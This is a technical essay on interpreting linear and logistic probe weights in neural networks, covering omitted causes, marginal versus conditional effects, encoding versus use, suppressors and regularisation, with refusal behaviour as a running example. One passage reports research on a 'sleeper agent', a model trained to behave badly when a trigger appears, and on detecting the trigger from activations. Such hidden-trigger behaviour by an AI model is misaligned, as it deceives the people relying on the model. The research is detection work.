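Features that are usually absent do not have an elliptical distribution, and the direction of a probe's weights on them can shift. Suppose each prompt contains feature A, feature B or neither. The log-odds of refusal are zero with neither feature, and A adds 1 while B adds 3. An omitted cause adds 2 to the log-odds on half of all prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. Averaging the probabilities gives a refusal rate of 50% with neither feature, 61% with A and 86% with B. A probe on the two features then has weights of 0.45 and 1.83, so B seems about four times as strong as A instead of three. The weights keep their signs and order, but their direction turns by about five degrees.

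A detector is useful if it ranks the right activations highest. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, as Cramer points out for companies that use logistic regression to select likely customers. Researchers who normalise a probe's weight vector to unit length, for example to steer with it, remove the common factor. A detector that lacks an important cause performs worse than one that has it because it has less information. Scaling up its weights would not help, and would do harm if anyone used the predicted probabilities.

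### Bias or a different quantity

The estimand is the quantity an analyst sets out to estimate. The short regression is biased if the estimand is the conditional effect, but not if it is the marginal effect, which averages over the other causes. Researchers disagree about which effect people usually want and about what to call the difference between the two.

Kuha and Mills (2017) make the main defence of logistic regression in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*. They accept the mathematics but argue that a change in the scale of the hidden score matters only if that score is real and of interest. They examined 84 articles that cited Mood and analysed a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or owning a house. None explicitly distinguished the outcome from a hidden score. In 17% of them, the outcome arguably reflected a real quantity, such as the intensity of pain, and in almost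 all of those the researchers had measured that quantity on a finer scale before reducing it to two values.

Kuha and Mills also argue that every effect belongs to a particular group of people. They see no paradox in an odds ratio that is the same for men and for women but smaller for everyone together, because these are three different groups and each number is correct for its own group. The blog post *Logistic regression is not fucked* answers the objection that the smaller number describes no one. If every point is red or blue and the slope is 2 for each colour, the post says, a slope of 1 applies to points whose colour we don't know.

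Mood is concerned with effects on individuals. Every student is either a boy or a girl, and the coefficient of IQ from the regression without sex is too small for all of them. Adding other good predictors besides sex would bring the coefficient even closer to the effect on an individual. But she wrote in the same paper that neither the averaged curve nor the separate curves are inherently wrong. By 2017 she thought the problem lay entirely in how people interpret the results, and found it hard to justify calling the coefficients biased.

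Norton and Dowd agree with Mood. They write that there is no single odds ratio to discover, because each one depends on the data and on the causes in the equation, and they recommend average effects on probability for most purposes. Kuha and Mills disagree with them more about good practice than about statistics, and would let researchers who say which population they mean keep reporting and comparing coefficients.

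The US Food and Drug Administration has taken a similar position. According to Li, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the agency allows both kinds of effect in its 2023 guidance, and asks companies to discuss their plans with it if they intend to use a conditional one. Li and colleagues treat the two as different estimands, though they keep an older term, "bias factor", for the relation between them. They also note that if a treatment has no effect on anyone, both odds ratios equal 1. Leaving out an unrelated cause therefore cannot create an effect where there is none, but it can make a real effect harder to detect, because the test loses power in small samples.

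For probes, the defenders seem right that the short coefficient correctly summarises how the behaviour varies with the feature across the prompts used to train the probe. Their case is weaker when someone applies the probe to other prompts.

### When the omitted cause varies more or less

The marginal coefficient depends on how much the omitted cause varies between prompts, so a coefficient estimated in training can be wrong when the probe is used on prompts where that variation is different.

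The arithmetic is exact in a probit model. Suppose the probability of refusal is Φ(f₁ + f₂), where f₁ is harm and f₂ is strictness, as before. The two are unrelated and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and f₁ has a standard deviation of 1. A company trains a probe for f₁ on its own test prompts, where the instructions are fairly uniform and f₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5. It then releases the model to many operators whose instructions vary widely, and the standard deviation of f₂ rises to 2.

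| | Test prompts | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of f₂ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight of f₁ with f₂ held fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of f₁ without f₂ | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Refusal rate at f₁ = 2 | 96% | 81% |
| Average partial effect of f₁ (percentage points per unit) | 27 | 16 |

The correct marginal weight has halved, although the network responds to harm as it did before. If the company keeps using the old probe, it will expect the model to refuse 96% of requests at f₁ = 2, when the model refuses 81%. The probe still ranks requests in the right order, but its probabilities and any thresholds based on them are wrong.

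The average partial effect also changes, from 27 points to 16. Wooldridge's result applies when f₂ is left out of the equation, but not when the amount f₂ varies changes. An analyst who had measured f₂ and included it would find the same drop, but she could identify its cause and could have predicted it by averaging over the new spread of f₂ in the test prompts.

Kuha and Mills would reply that the prompts before and after release are two populations with two different effects, and that neither estimate is mistaken. That is true, but the company has data on only one of the populations when it has to make its decision. The problem gets worse if f₁ and f₂ are unrelated in the tests but correlated after release, for example because operators who attract harmful requests also write stricter instructions. Confounding then comes on top of the change in spread. (There are ways to bound such errors,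 but they require assumptions about the omitted cause.)

### When a user needs the conditional effect

The marginal effect is enough to describe how often a behaviour occurs at each level of a feature, on prompts like those in the training data. It is also enough to predict how the overall rate would change if the feature rose slightly on all of those prompts, provided the feature affects the behaviour.

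An engineer who wants to know what would happen if she raised the harm feature on a particular prompt with known instructions needs the conditional effect. Mood ran simulations with the same coefficients as the logistic refusal example, 1 for the measured cause and 2 for the omitted one, and calculated the slope for a case with average values of both. When half of all cases were a "yes", the slope was 25 percentage points per unit, while the short regression gave 16. When she lowered the overall rate to 14%, the slope was 4 points, while the short regression gave 8. The short regression's coefficient was too small both times, but the effect on probability it implied for this case was too small the first time and too large the second. Knowing that omitted causes shrink coefficients is therefore not enough to tell whether the estimated effect for a given prompt is too small or too large.

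The conditional effect is also the better one to use in a setting where the other causes vary differently, as in the example of the company, and for deciding whether fine-tuning has changed a network's response to harm or only its response to something else. But a coefficient is conditional only on the causes in the equation. Mood notes that a regression that includes x₂ still averages over every other cause that nobody has measured, so conditional and marginal effects differ only in degree. If a researcher adds the strictness of the instructions to her probe, she gets the effect of harm with strictness held fixed, but still averaged over the language of the request, the length of the conversation and whatever else affects refusals.

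## The view that probe weights show what can be read, not what acts

On the third view, a probe's weights show what can be read from a network's activations, not which activations affect its output. The other two views, that a weight is too small and that it is right on average, both depend on the weight being an estimate of an effect. But fitting a probe only finds the combination of activations that best predicts the label, without using any information about what the network's later layers do with them. An activation can therefore get a large weight even if it has no influence on the output, or a small weight even if it is influential. If this view is right, correcting the weights for omitted causes would not make them measures of influence.

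### Encoding and use

A network encodes a property if a probe can recover it from the network's activations, and uses the property if changing that information would change the network's output. Language researchers began to stress this difference around 2019, after several years of using probes to recover parts of speech, syntactic structure and many other properties from language models.

An accurate probe may not even show that the model encodes a property, because the probe might have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these tags. A probe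 can learn random tags only by memorising words. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. It was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real tags but much better at memorising, so its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to the design of these control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag and the task hardly resembles language. Researchers still use adapted versions of control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step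 reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

A control task tests the probe, and passing it shows only that the network encodes the property. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) cite that result and propose testing whether a model uses a property by deleting the information and seeing whether the output gets worse.

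The researchers worked with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions it relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

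| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
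| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries well from BERT, but of the two, BERT relies only on parts of speech. The result for syntactic relations is harder to interpret, because deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random did nearly as much damage as removing the information about those relations.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the property's importance (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence for a general rule, since a rank correlation over six cases must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The input in these tests also included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting the directions that encode the ends of phrases then lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage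 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly after all.

Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance after a property is deleted does not prove that the network ignores that property, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. Deletion can also leave traces of the property behind or damage other properties. But they accept the main conclusion that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the information it reads affects the network's output, citing Hewitt and Liang and a 2022 review of probing by Belinkov.

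### Filters and patterns

An accurate probe's weights are harder to interpret than its accuracy. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why for brain recordings, and their algebra applies to any linear probe.

Suppose a signal s, such as the truth of a statement, affects several activations. The pattern a lists how much each activation changes when s rises by one unit:

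x = a·s + noise.

The noise includes everything else that makes the activations vary, such as the topic of the text. A probe works in the opposite direction. Its weights form a filter w, which combines the activations into an estimate of the signal:

estimate of s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A good filter has to pick up the signal and also cancel the noise, and a single weight may serve either purpose. To find the pattern that belongs to a filter, we can regress each activation on the filter's output. The slope for each activation is its covariance with the output divided by the output's variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, these covariances are the entries of Σw, so

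a = Σw / (variance of the filter's output).

With two activations, this means that

a₁ is proportional to var(x₁)·w₁ + cov(x₁, x₂)·w₂, and

a₂ is proportional to cov(x₁, x₂)·w₁ + var(x₂)·w₂.

If the activations are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the weight multiplied by that activation's variance. The weight and the pattern entry then have the same sign, and a weight of zero means the activation does not carry the signal. If the activations are correlated, the pattern entry can be zero even where the weight is large.

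Haufe and colleagues give an example with two recording channels. The first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the second contains no information about the class. For the second channel, the formula correctly gives −0.30·1 + 0.15·2 = 0.

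They also simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels containing a class signal, a stronger distracting signal and random noise, and fitted logistic regressions to them. The weights had an average correlation with the true pattern of 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and 0.65 to 0.76 with one. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. The conversion is useful only if the filter extracts the signal well, because any noise left in its output also enters the pattern.

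Some neuroscientists now routinely convert their weights. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this for magnetic recordings of brain activity, but keeps only the size of each converted weight, because factors such as the choice of class labels and the penalty on weights can affect its sign.

### A variable that only cancels noise

The simplest case has a label z, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and two activations:

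x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The noise η is unrelated to the label. It could be prompt length, with x₁ responding to both truth and length and x₂ only to length. Then x₁ − x₂ = z, so the weights (1, −1) recover the label perfectly. x₂ gets as much weight as x₁, although a probe that used x₂ alone would do no better than chance. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this case and a more general version, and show that many feature-attribution methods also assign importance to the suppressor.

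Now suppose the analyst leaves out x₂. If η has a variance of 1, an ordinary linear regression of z on x₁ alone gives a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. The weight shrinks because x₁ is a noisy measurement and the regression can no longer use x₂ to subtract the noise. This differs from the shrinkage specific to logistic regression, which does not occur in linear regression.

In a logistic regression, perfect prediction would make the weights grow without limit, so we need to add a little noise. Let η be normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let x₂ equal η plus an independent normal error with a variance of 0.25. The best guess of η from x₂ is then 0.8·x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.2. For two equally common classes centred at +1 and −1 with normal noise, the log-odds are the measured value times 2 divided by the noise variance. This gives

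with both activations: log-odds = 10·x₁ − 8·x₂

with x₁ alone: log-odds = 2·x₁.

Leaving out x₂ reduces the weight on x₁ by 80% and the probe's accuracy from 99% to 84%. Both equations are exact for the variables they include. As in any concept probe, neither weight measures an effect of x₁ on the label.

The weight can also grow when the analyst omits an activation. Suppose both activations carry the signal, each with noise of variance 1, and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. A probe on both gives each a weight of 1.33, while a probe on x₁ alone gives it a weight of 2. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, which is Lung-Fei Lee's condition for a harmless omission, the weight is 2 either way. The effect of an omission on a concept probe's weights thus depends on how the activations vary together among examples with the same label. The rescaling factor does not describe these changes,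 because it assumes that the omitted variable causes the label and is unrelated to the measured one.

### The difference of class means

The pattern in this example is (1, 0), and comparing averages is a simpler way to find it. On average, x₁ is 2 higher for "yes" than for "no", and x₂ is the same for both. The difference for x₁ is still 2 if the analyst hasn't recorded x₂.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, make this argument for neural networks in general. They write an activation h as

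h = z·v + k·u + noise,

where z is the amount of the concept, v is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and k and u are the amount and direction of another concept. If z is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, and is unrelated to k and to the noise, the other terms cancel in the difference of means and leave 2v. A least-squares probe instead finds a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹v. This differs from v unless the activations vary equally in all directions or v happens to be one of the main axes of their variation.

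The argument assumes that the concept moves activations in the same direction whatever else is in the text, and that it is unrelated to the other concepts and the noise in the examples used to estimate v. Fel and colleagues suggest a balanced set of contrasting examples for this purpose. If k is higher by g on average when the concept is present, the difference of means is 2v + g·u. For example, if the harmful prompts in a dataset are also longer than the harmless ones, the difference of means combines harm and length. Averaging does not remove this confounding.

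The effect of ablation depends on which direction we remove. If we remove the probe's direction (1, −1) from the two activations in the first example, each becomes their average, z/2 + η. The label is still readable, and x₂, which had no information about the label before, now does. If we remove the pattern direction (1, 0), only x₂ = η is left and the label is gone. This helps explain why Elazar and colleagues had to delete so many directions, since removing a probe's direction generally leaves information that another linear probe can find.

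Fel and colleagues compared the least-squares probe with the difference of means on images of land birds and water birds. Every land bird in the training images had land behind it and every water bird had water, so a classifier could tell them apart by the background alone. They penalised the classifier during training for relying on a chosen background direction, then measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. They tried a range of directions between the probe and the difference of means, and some beyond. At the probe's end of the range, accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved towards the difference of means and levelled off around it. The difference of means therefore seems to be a better estimate of the direction in which this network represents the background, though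 the test covers only one image dataset.

Knowing where a concept lies does not show whether the network uses it. Suppose the later layers respond to a weighted sum of the activation's components, with weights r, and raising the concept by one unit adds v to the activation. Their response then changes by r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + …. This sum may be zero even if a probe reads the concept perfectly. The probe's weights do not appear in the sum, and its training data contain no information about r.

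### When the label is a behaviour

A behaviour probe's training data do contain such information, because the later layers produce the label. If refusals depend on a weighted sum of the activations, a probe trained on refusals partly estimates the weights in that sum. Haufe and colleagues allow for such a reversal. They say that when experiments control brain activity directly and measure its effect on behaviour, researchers need a model of how the activity produces the behaviour.

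In this setting, the difference of means can make a feature with no effect look important. In the refusal example, the log-odds of refusal were 1·f₁ + 2·f₂, where f₁ is harm and f₂ is the strictness of the instructions. Suppose a third feature, f₃, tracks rude language. It has the same variance as f₁ and a correlation of 0.8 with it, but it is unrelated to f₂ and has no effect on refusal. A probe on all three features correctly gives f₃ a weight of zero. But the difference in the mean of f₃ between refused and answered prompts is 80% as large as the difference for f₁.

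The difference of means for f₁ also depends on f₂, even though it can be calculated without measuring f₂. This difference equals the covariance of f₁ with refusal divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall refusal rate. If f₁ is normally distributed, its average partial effect is the same covariance divided by the variance of f₁. The difference of means is therefore another marginal quantity and does not give the effect of harm with strictness held fixed.

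A suppressor can also be a real cause of a behaviour. Suppose a network refuses whenever x₁ − x₂ is above zero, with x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η as before. Across ordinary prompts, x₂ is unrelated to refusal. But raising x₂ by 3 while leaving x₁ unchanged turns every refusal into an answer. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, x₂ would not be important, although the network's decision depends on it.

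The third view is therefore strongest for concept probes. A behaviour probe's weights can approximate effects if the probe includes all the relevant causes. Otherwise, the weights may be attenuated or confounded.

### Finding candidate causes

Probes can still help researchers look for causes. Barez and colleagues recommend using them to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the network. Some of these hypotheses hold up. According to their survey, Giulianelli and colleagues first showed in 2018 that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) also used interventions to confirm concept directions that probes had found. Arditi and colleagues (2024) strongly changed a model's tendency to refuse by intervening along a difference of means for refusal.

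Such an intervention shows that the direction can influence the output, but it may not reproduce what the network normally does. In the suppressor example, steering along the probe's weights raises x₁ and lowers x₂, while changing the concept affects only x₁. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can alter several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

A direction can also separate two kinds of prompt very accurately without any evidence that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in its prompt. The researchers found a direction by comparing the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time,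 although none of the examples used to find it contained the trigger. The researchers suggested that activations with and without the trigger are so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, high accuracy cannot show which of these directions, if any, affects the behaviour.

*Much Easier Said Than Done*, a study of four image-recognition networks, compared the units that probes pick out with those whose removal harms performance. Removing highly selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image, did little or no damage. The two sets overlapped only weakly, but that overlap probably explains why probes are somewhat useful for understanding these networks. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This makes sense because removing a unit that is almost always near zero changes little, however well it separates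 the classes.

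## What is left out when a probe reads a whole activation vector

A researcher who fits a probe to one feature, as in the refusal example, leaves out every other cause of refusal. But most probes read a whole activation, which can represent many causes at once. The network itself also adds no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a language model's forward pass gives identical results every time a server processes the same set of requests. (The forward pass is the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.) If the activation determines the behaviour, a probe on the activation might seem to leave nothing out.

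### Causes that a probe can miss

Each layer of a transformer can copy information from earlier token positions. Suppose a probe reads layer 20 at the last token of the prompt. If the model doesn't copy information about the strictness of the operator's instructions from near the start to that token until layer 25, the activation at layer 20 lacks that cause of refusal.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) shows how the place of a cause can shift between layers. It tests how a model's own "Yes" or "No" influences its next answers. The researchers took a conversation where the model had answered "No" and, starting at a chosen layer, replaced the internal state at the answer token with the state from a "Yes" conversation. Starting at the input reproduced the answer's whole influence, but starting at deeper layers reproduced less and less of it, because information about the answer had already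 reached later positions. Some causes are entirely at positions that a probe doesn't read, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found for many of the features it tested.

Whether an unread position acts as an independent cause depends on the prompts. If researchers pair requests with operators' instructions at random, the instructions are unrelated to the requests, and leaving them out shrinks the probe's weights. In real conversations, operators with strict instructions may receive different requests, in which case leaving out the instructions also causes confounding.

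Unread layers are a smaller problem. Earlier layers affect the next token's probabilities only through the probed layer's activations across all positions, and later layers compute their results from those same activations. A probe that read every position at one layer would therefore miss no cause of those probabilities. This doesn't hold for behaviours that take several tokens, because the model processes each new token from the first layer up and reuses what the early layers computed at previous positions. Since all layers process the same prompt, an unread layer's contribution will rarely be independent of what the probe reads.

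A cause can also be present in the activation and still be missing from a linear probe. Suppose f₁ is the harm feature, f₂ is +1 if the request is in English and −1 if it isn't, and f₃ is the same for the operator's instructions. The three are unrelated, both languages are equally common, and the model refuses more often when the languages differ:

log-odds of refusal = f₁ − 2·f₂·f₃.

A linear probe on all three features gives f₂ and f₃ weights of zero and f₁ a weight of 0.49 instead of 1. The product f₂·f₃ is an omitted independent cause, even though the activation determines it. Adding the product to the probe as a fourth input would bring the weight of f₁ back to 1. Other nonlinear terms, such as the square of f₁, depend on a feature the probe already reads, so the rescaling factor does not apply to them.

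Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied another kind of nonlinearity, in data that lie on a curved surface. A linear probe depends on straight-line distances, which on a sphere never exceed the diameter, however long the route along the surface. Nonlinear probes recovered some of the class separation that linear probes missed.

For an AI agent, many causes of the outcome arise only after the probe has read the activation. Whether the agent completes a task may depend on what a search returns or how a user replies. Some of these causes are independent of the activation, such as whether a website happens to be down, and omitting them shrinks the probe's weights. But the model chooses its search query, so if a feature leads it to write better queries, the better results are part of that feature's effect. By a later turn, more of the outside events have happened,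 and the activation may contain information about them. In a study that probes an agent at several turns, such as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a feature's weight could therefore rise from turn to turn even if its effect stayed the same.

When the next token determines whether the model refuses or answers, sampling that token at random does not shrink the coefficients of a logistic regression, but it does set their scale. Drawing the token with the computed probabilities is equivalent to adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total. The difference between two such numbers has the standard logistic distribution, which is exactly the noise that logistic regression assumes. The temperature setting divides the scores before the draw, so halving the temperature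 doubles every coefficient.

Randomly sampling tokens between the probed position and the token that decides the outcome shrinks the probe's weights. A model may write 500 tokens of reasoning before it refuses, and one early token can change everything that follows. The random numbers used in sampling are independent of the activation, so they are the clearest case of an omitted independent cause.

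Always picking the most likely token reduces this randomness but may not remove it. Thinking Machines points out that a server rounds its calculations differently depending on how many requests it handles together, and this number varies with how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

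The last candidate is errors in the labels, such as when an automatic grader mistakes a refusal for an answer. Random errors in a continuous outcome do not bias the slopes of a linear regression (Ting, 2025, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*), but random errors in yes-or-no labels shrink the weights of a logistic regression. For example, if an activation averages 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with normal noise of variance 1, its correct logistic weight is 2. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels lowers the weight to 1.46, and flipping 10% lowers it to 1.13. An omitted cause would also shrink the weight, but label errors occur after the hidden score has determined the outcome, so the rescaling factor does not predict their effect.

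Hai and Li describe a similar dilution in probes for social bias. These probes are almost perfect on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". But if only 30% of the texts mention gender, even an ideal probe correctly ranks two texts from opposite classes only about three quarters of the time. A nonlinear probe cannot do better, because the other 70% contain no evidence of their label.

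Behaviour probes therefore nearly always omit some causes of the behaviour, even when they read a whole activation vector. How much of what they omit is independent of the activation will differ between a one-word answer and a long agent run.

### If nothing were left out

Suppose a probe did include every cause. The simplest case has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and no noise:

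y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

A probe on both inputs can classify every example correctly by giving them equal positive weights. Larger weights always fit better, so they grow without limit during fitting. For an example with x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, weights of 2 give the correct answer a probability of 73%, and weights of 20 give it 99.995%.

Given x₁ alone, the probability of "yes" is Φ(x₁), because the outcome is "yes" whenever x₂ is greater than −x₁. Leaving out x₂ therefore makes the weight finite, since this is a probit model with a slope of exactly 1. A logistic regression approximates the same curve with a weight of about 1.7.

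Now add normal noise with standard deviation σ to x₁ + x₂. Since coefficients are relative to the noise, the probit weight of x₁ is 1/σ when the probe includes x₂ and 1/√(1 + σ²) when it doesn't:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight of x₁ with x₂ | Weight of x₁ without x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | no limit | 1 |

In every row, one unit of x₁ adds 1 to the score, but the weight in the complete probe rises from 1 to infinity as the noise disappears. In the last row, the probe without x₂ is not wrong about anything we would want to know, even though the rescaling factor indicates total attenuation. Raising x₁ by one unit in every case changes 26% of cases from "no" to "yes", and this probe, a probit model with a weight of 1, predicts exactly 26%.

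We can call a probe's weights too small only if there is a correct value to compare them with. When a network always gives the same answer to a prompt, including all the causes leaves no noise, so the log-odds have no finite slope to serve as the correct value. In the refusal example, the correct value was 1 only because the invented model still chose at random once f₁ and f₂ were fixed. For a real model, a researcher has to say which causes she is holding fixed and what randomness remains. One natural choice for the remaining randomness is the final draw of a token at a temperature of 1, since the model computes those log-odds itself and the researcher can read them off.

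### Independent causes and independent consequences

For a concept probe, suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and x₁ and x₂ each have a mean of 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with normal noise of variance 1. The two noise terms are unrelated. At a given value of x₁, the odds of "yes" are the ratio of the two bell curves:

exp(−(x₁ − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x₁ + 1)²/2) = exp(2x₁).

So a probe on x₁ alone has log-odds of 2x₁. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent among examples with the same label, a probe on both multiplies their odds, which adds their log-odds:

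log-odds of "yes" = 2x₁ + 2x₂.

Leaving out x₂ lowers the probe's accuracy from 92% to 84% but doesn't shrink the weight of x₁, which is 2 in both probes.

This example meets Lee's condition for a harmless omission, independence among examples with the same label. It is easy to confuse with independence across all examples, but the two cannot both hold here. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ across all examples is their average covariance within the labels plus

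p(1 − p)·d₁·d₂,

where p is the share of "yes" labels, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the means of x₁ and x₂ between "yes" and "no". If both means differ between the labels, this extra term isn't zero, so the covariance within labels and the overall covariance can't both be zero. In the concept probe, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of zero within each label and 0.5 overall. In the threshold example it is zero overall and −0.47 within each label.

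Linear regression gives the opposite pattern of results (with the label coded as 1 and −1):

| | Threshold example, x₁ and x₂ | Threshold example, x₁ alone | Concept probe, x₁ and x₂ | Concept probe, x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weight of x₁ | no limit | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear weight of x₁ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Anyone who learned from linear regression to worry only about correlated omissions would therefore get both cases wrong in a logistic probe.

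Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, derive an exact formula that covers both situations when the treatment and the omitted characteristic are each either present or absent. If the treatment has the same odds ratio with and without the characteristic,

overall odds ratio = odds ratio within groups × R₀/R₁.

Here R₀ is the share of untreated people with a "yes" outcome who have the characteristic, divided by the same share for untreated people with a "no". R₁ is the same ratio for treated people. In the hypothetical trial from Willard and colleagues, R₀ is 4.2 and R₁ is 5.1, so the odds ratio is 5 within groups but 4.1 overall. If the characteristic were unrelated to treatment among people with the same outcome, R₀ and R₁ would be equal and cancel.

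The economist McFadden (1976), in *A Comment on Discriminant Analysis "Versus" Logit Analysis*, distinguished causal models, in which the features help produce the outcome, from what he called conjoint models. In a conjoint model, the probability of the outcome given the features and the distribution of the features given the outcome are just two descriptions of the same joint distribution.

Real concept probes will seldom meet Lee's condition exactly, because activations have influences in common besides the label, such as the topic and length of the text. Dropping one activation will therefore usually change the weights on the others, as it did in the suppressor example.

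### What else sets the size of a weight

The most obvious influence on the size of a probe's weights is the scale of the activations. If one network's activations vary ten times as much as another's, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect on the prediction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the average within-class variance per dimension, at layers of similar relative depth, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A change of one standard deviation is roughly 600 to 800 times as large in Gemma, so raw weights from the two models are not comparable. Standardising the activations solves this problem, but the weights then depend on how much each activation varies in the chosen prompts.

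Penalties on large weights matter just as much. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, point out that a penalty shrinks the weights and can also give the fit a solution when the unpenalized fit has none. Unpenalized probes commonly have no solution, because a probe with more weights than examples can usually separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The weights again grow without limit unless they are penalized, in which case their size depends largely on the penalty strength the researcher chose. Sadeghi and Becker add that as the penalty vanishes, the direction of the weights approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which need not be the direction that a very large sample would give.

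The penalty also changes which activations look important. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this for linear regression. They describe the activations in terms of uncorrelated directions (the principal components). The weight on each direction is then

covariance with the label / (variance of the direction + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 10 with the label, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01. Without a penalty their weights are 0.1 and 1, so the quiet direction gets ten times the weight of the loud one. With λ/n = 1, it gets a tenth.

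Some of these large weights are meaningless. Even a direction unrelated to the label has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, and dividing that covariance by a tiny variance gives a large weight. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years to 8,000 activations of Llama-2-7B, each with 4,096 numbers. They then copied the component along each probe's direction from one person's activation to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed as it should. For the probe without a penalty, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalty chosen to do well on this test reduced the error to 7.1. This suggests that the unpenalised probe had put most of its weight on directions that didn't affect the output.

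Small samples can also make logistic weights too large. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features and fitted a probe that included every cause and had no penalty. The estimated weights were about 50% too large on average, with a slope of 1.499 against the true weights. Their theory predicts this slope from the ratio of features to examples and the overall strength of the signal. Many probing studies have fewer than five examples per weight. At that ratio, an omission that shrinks the weights by a third could go unnoticed, because the two errors would roughly cancel.

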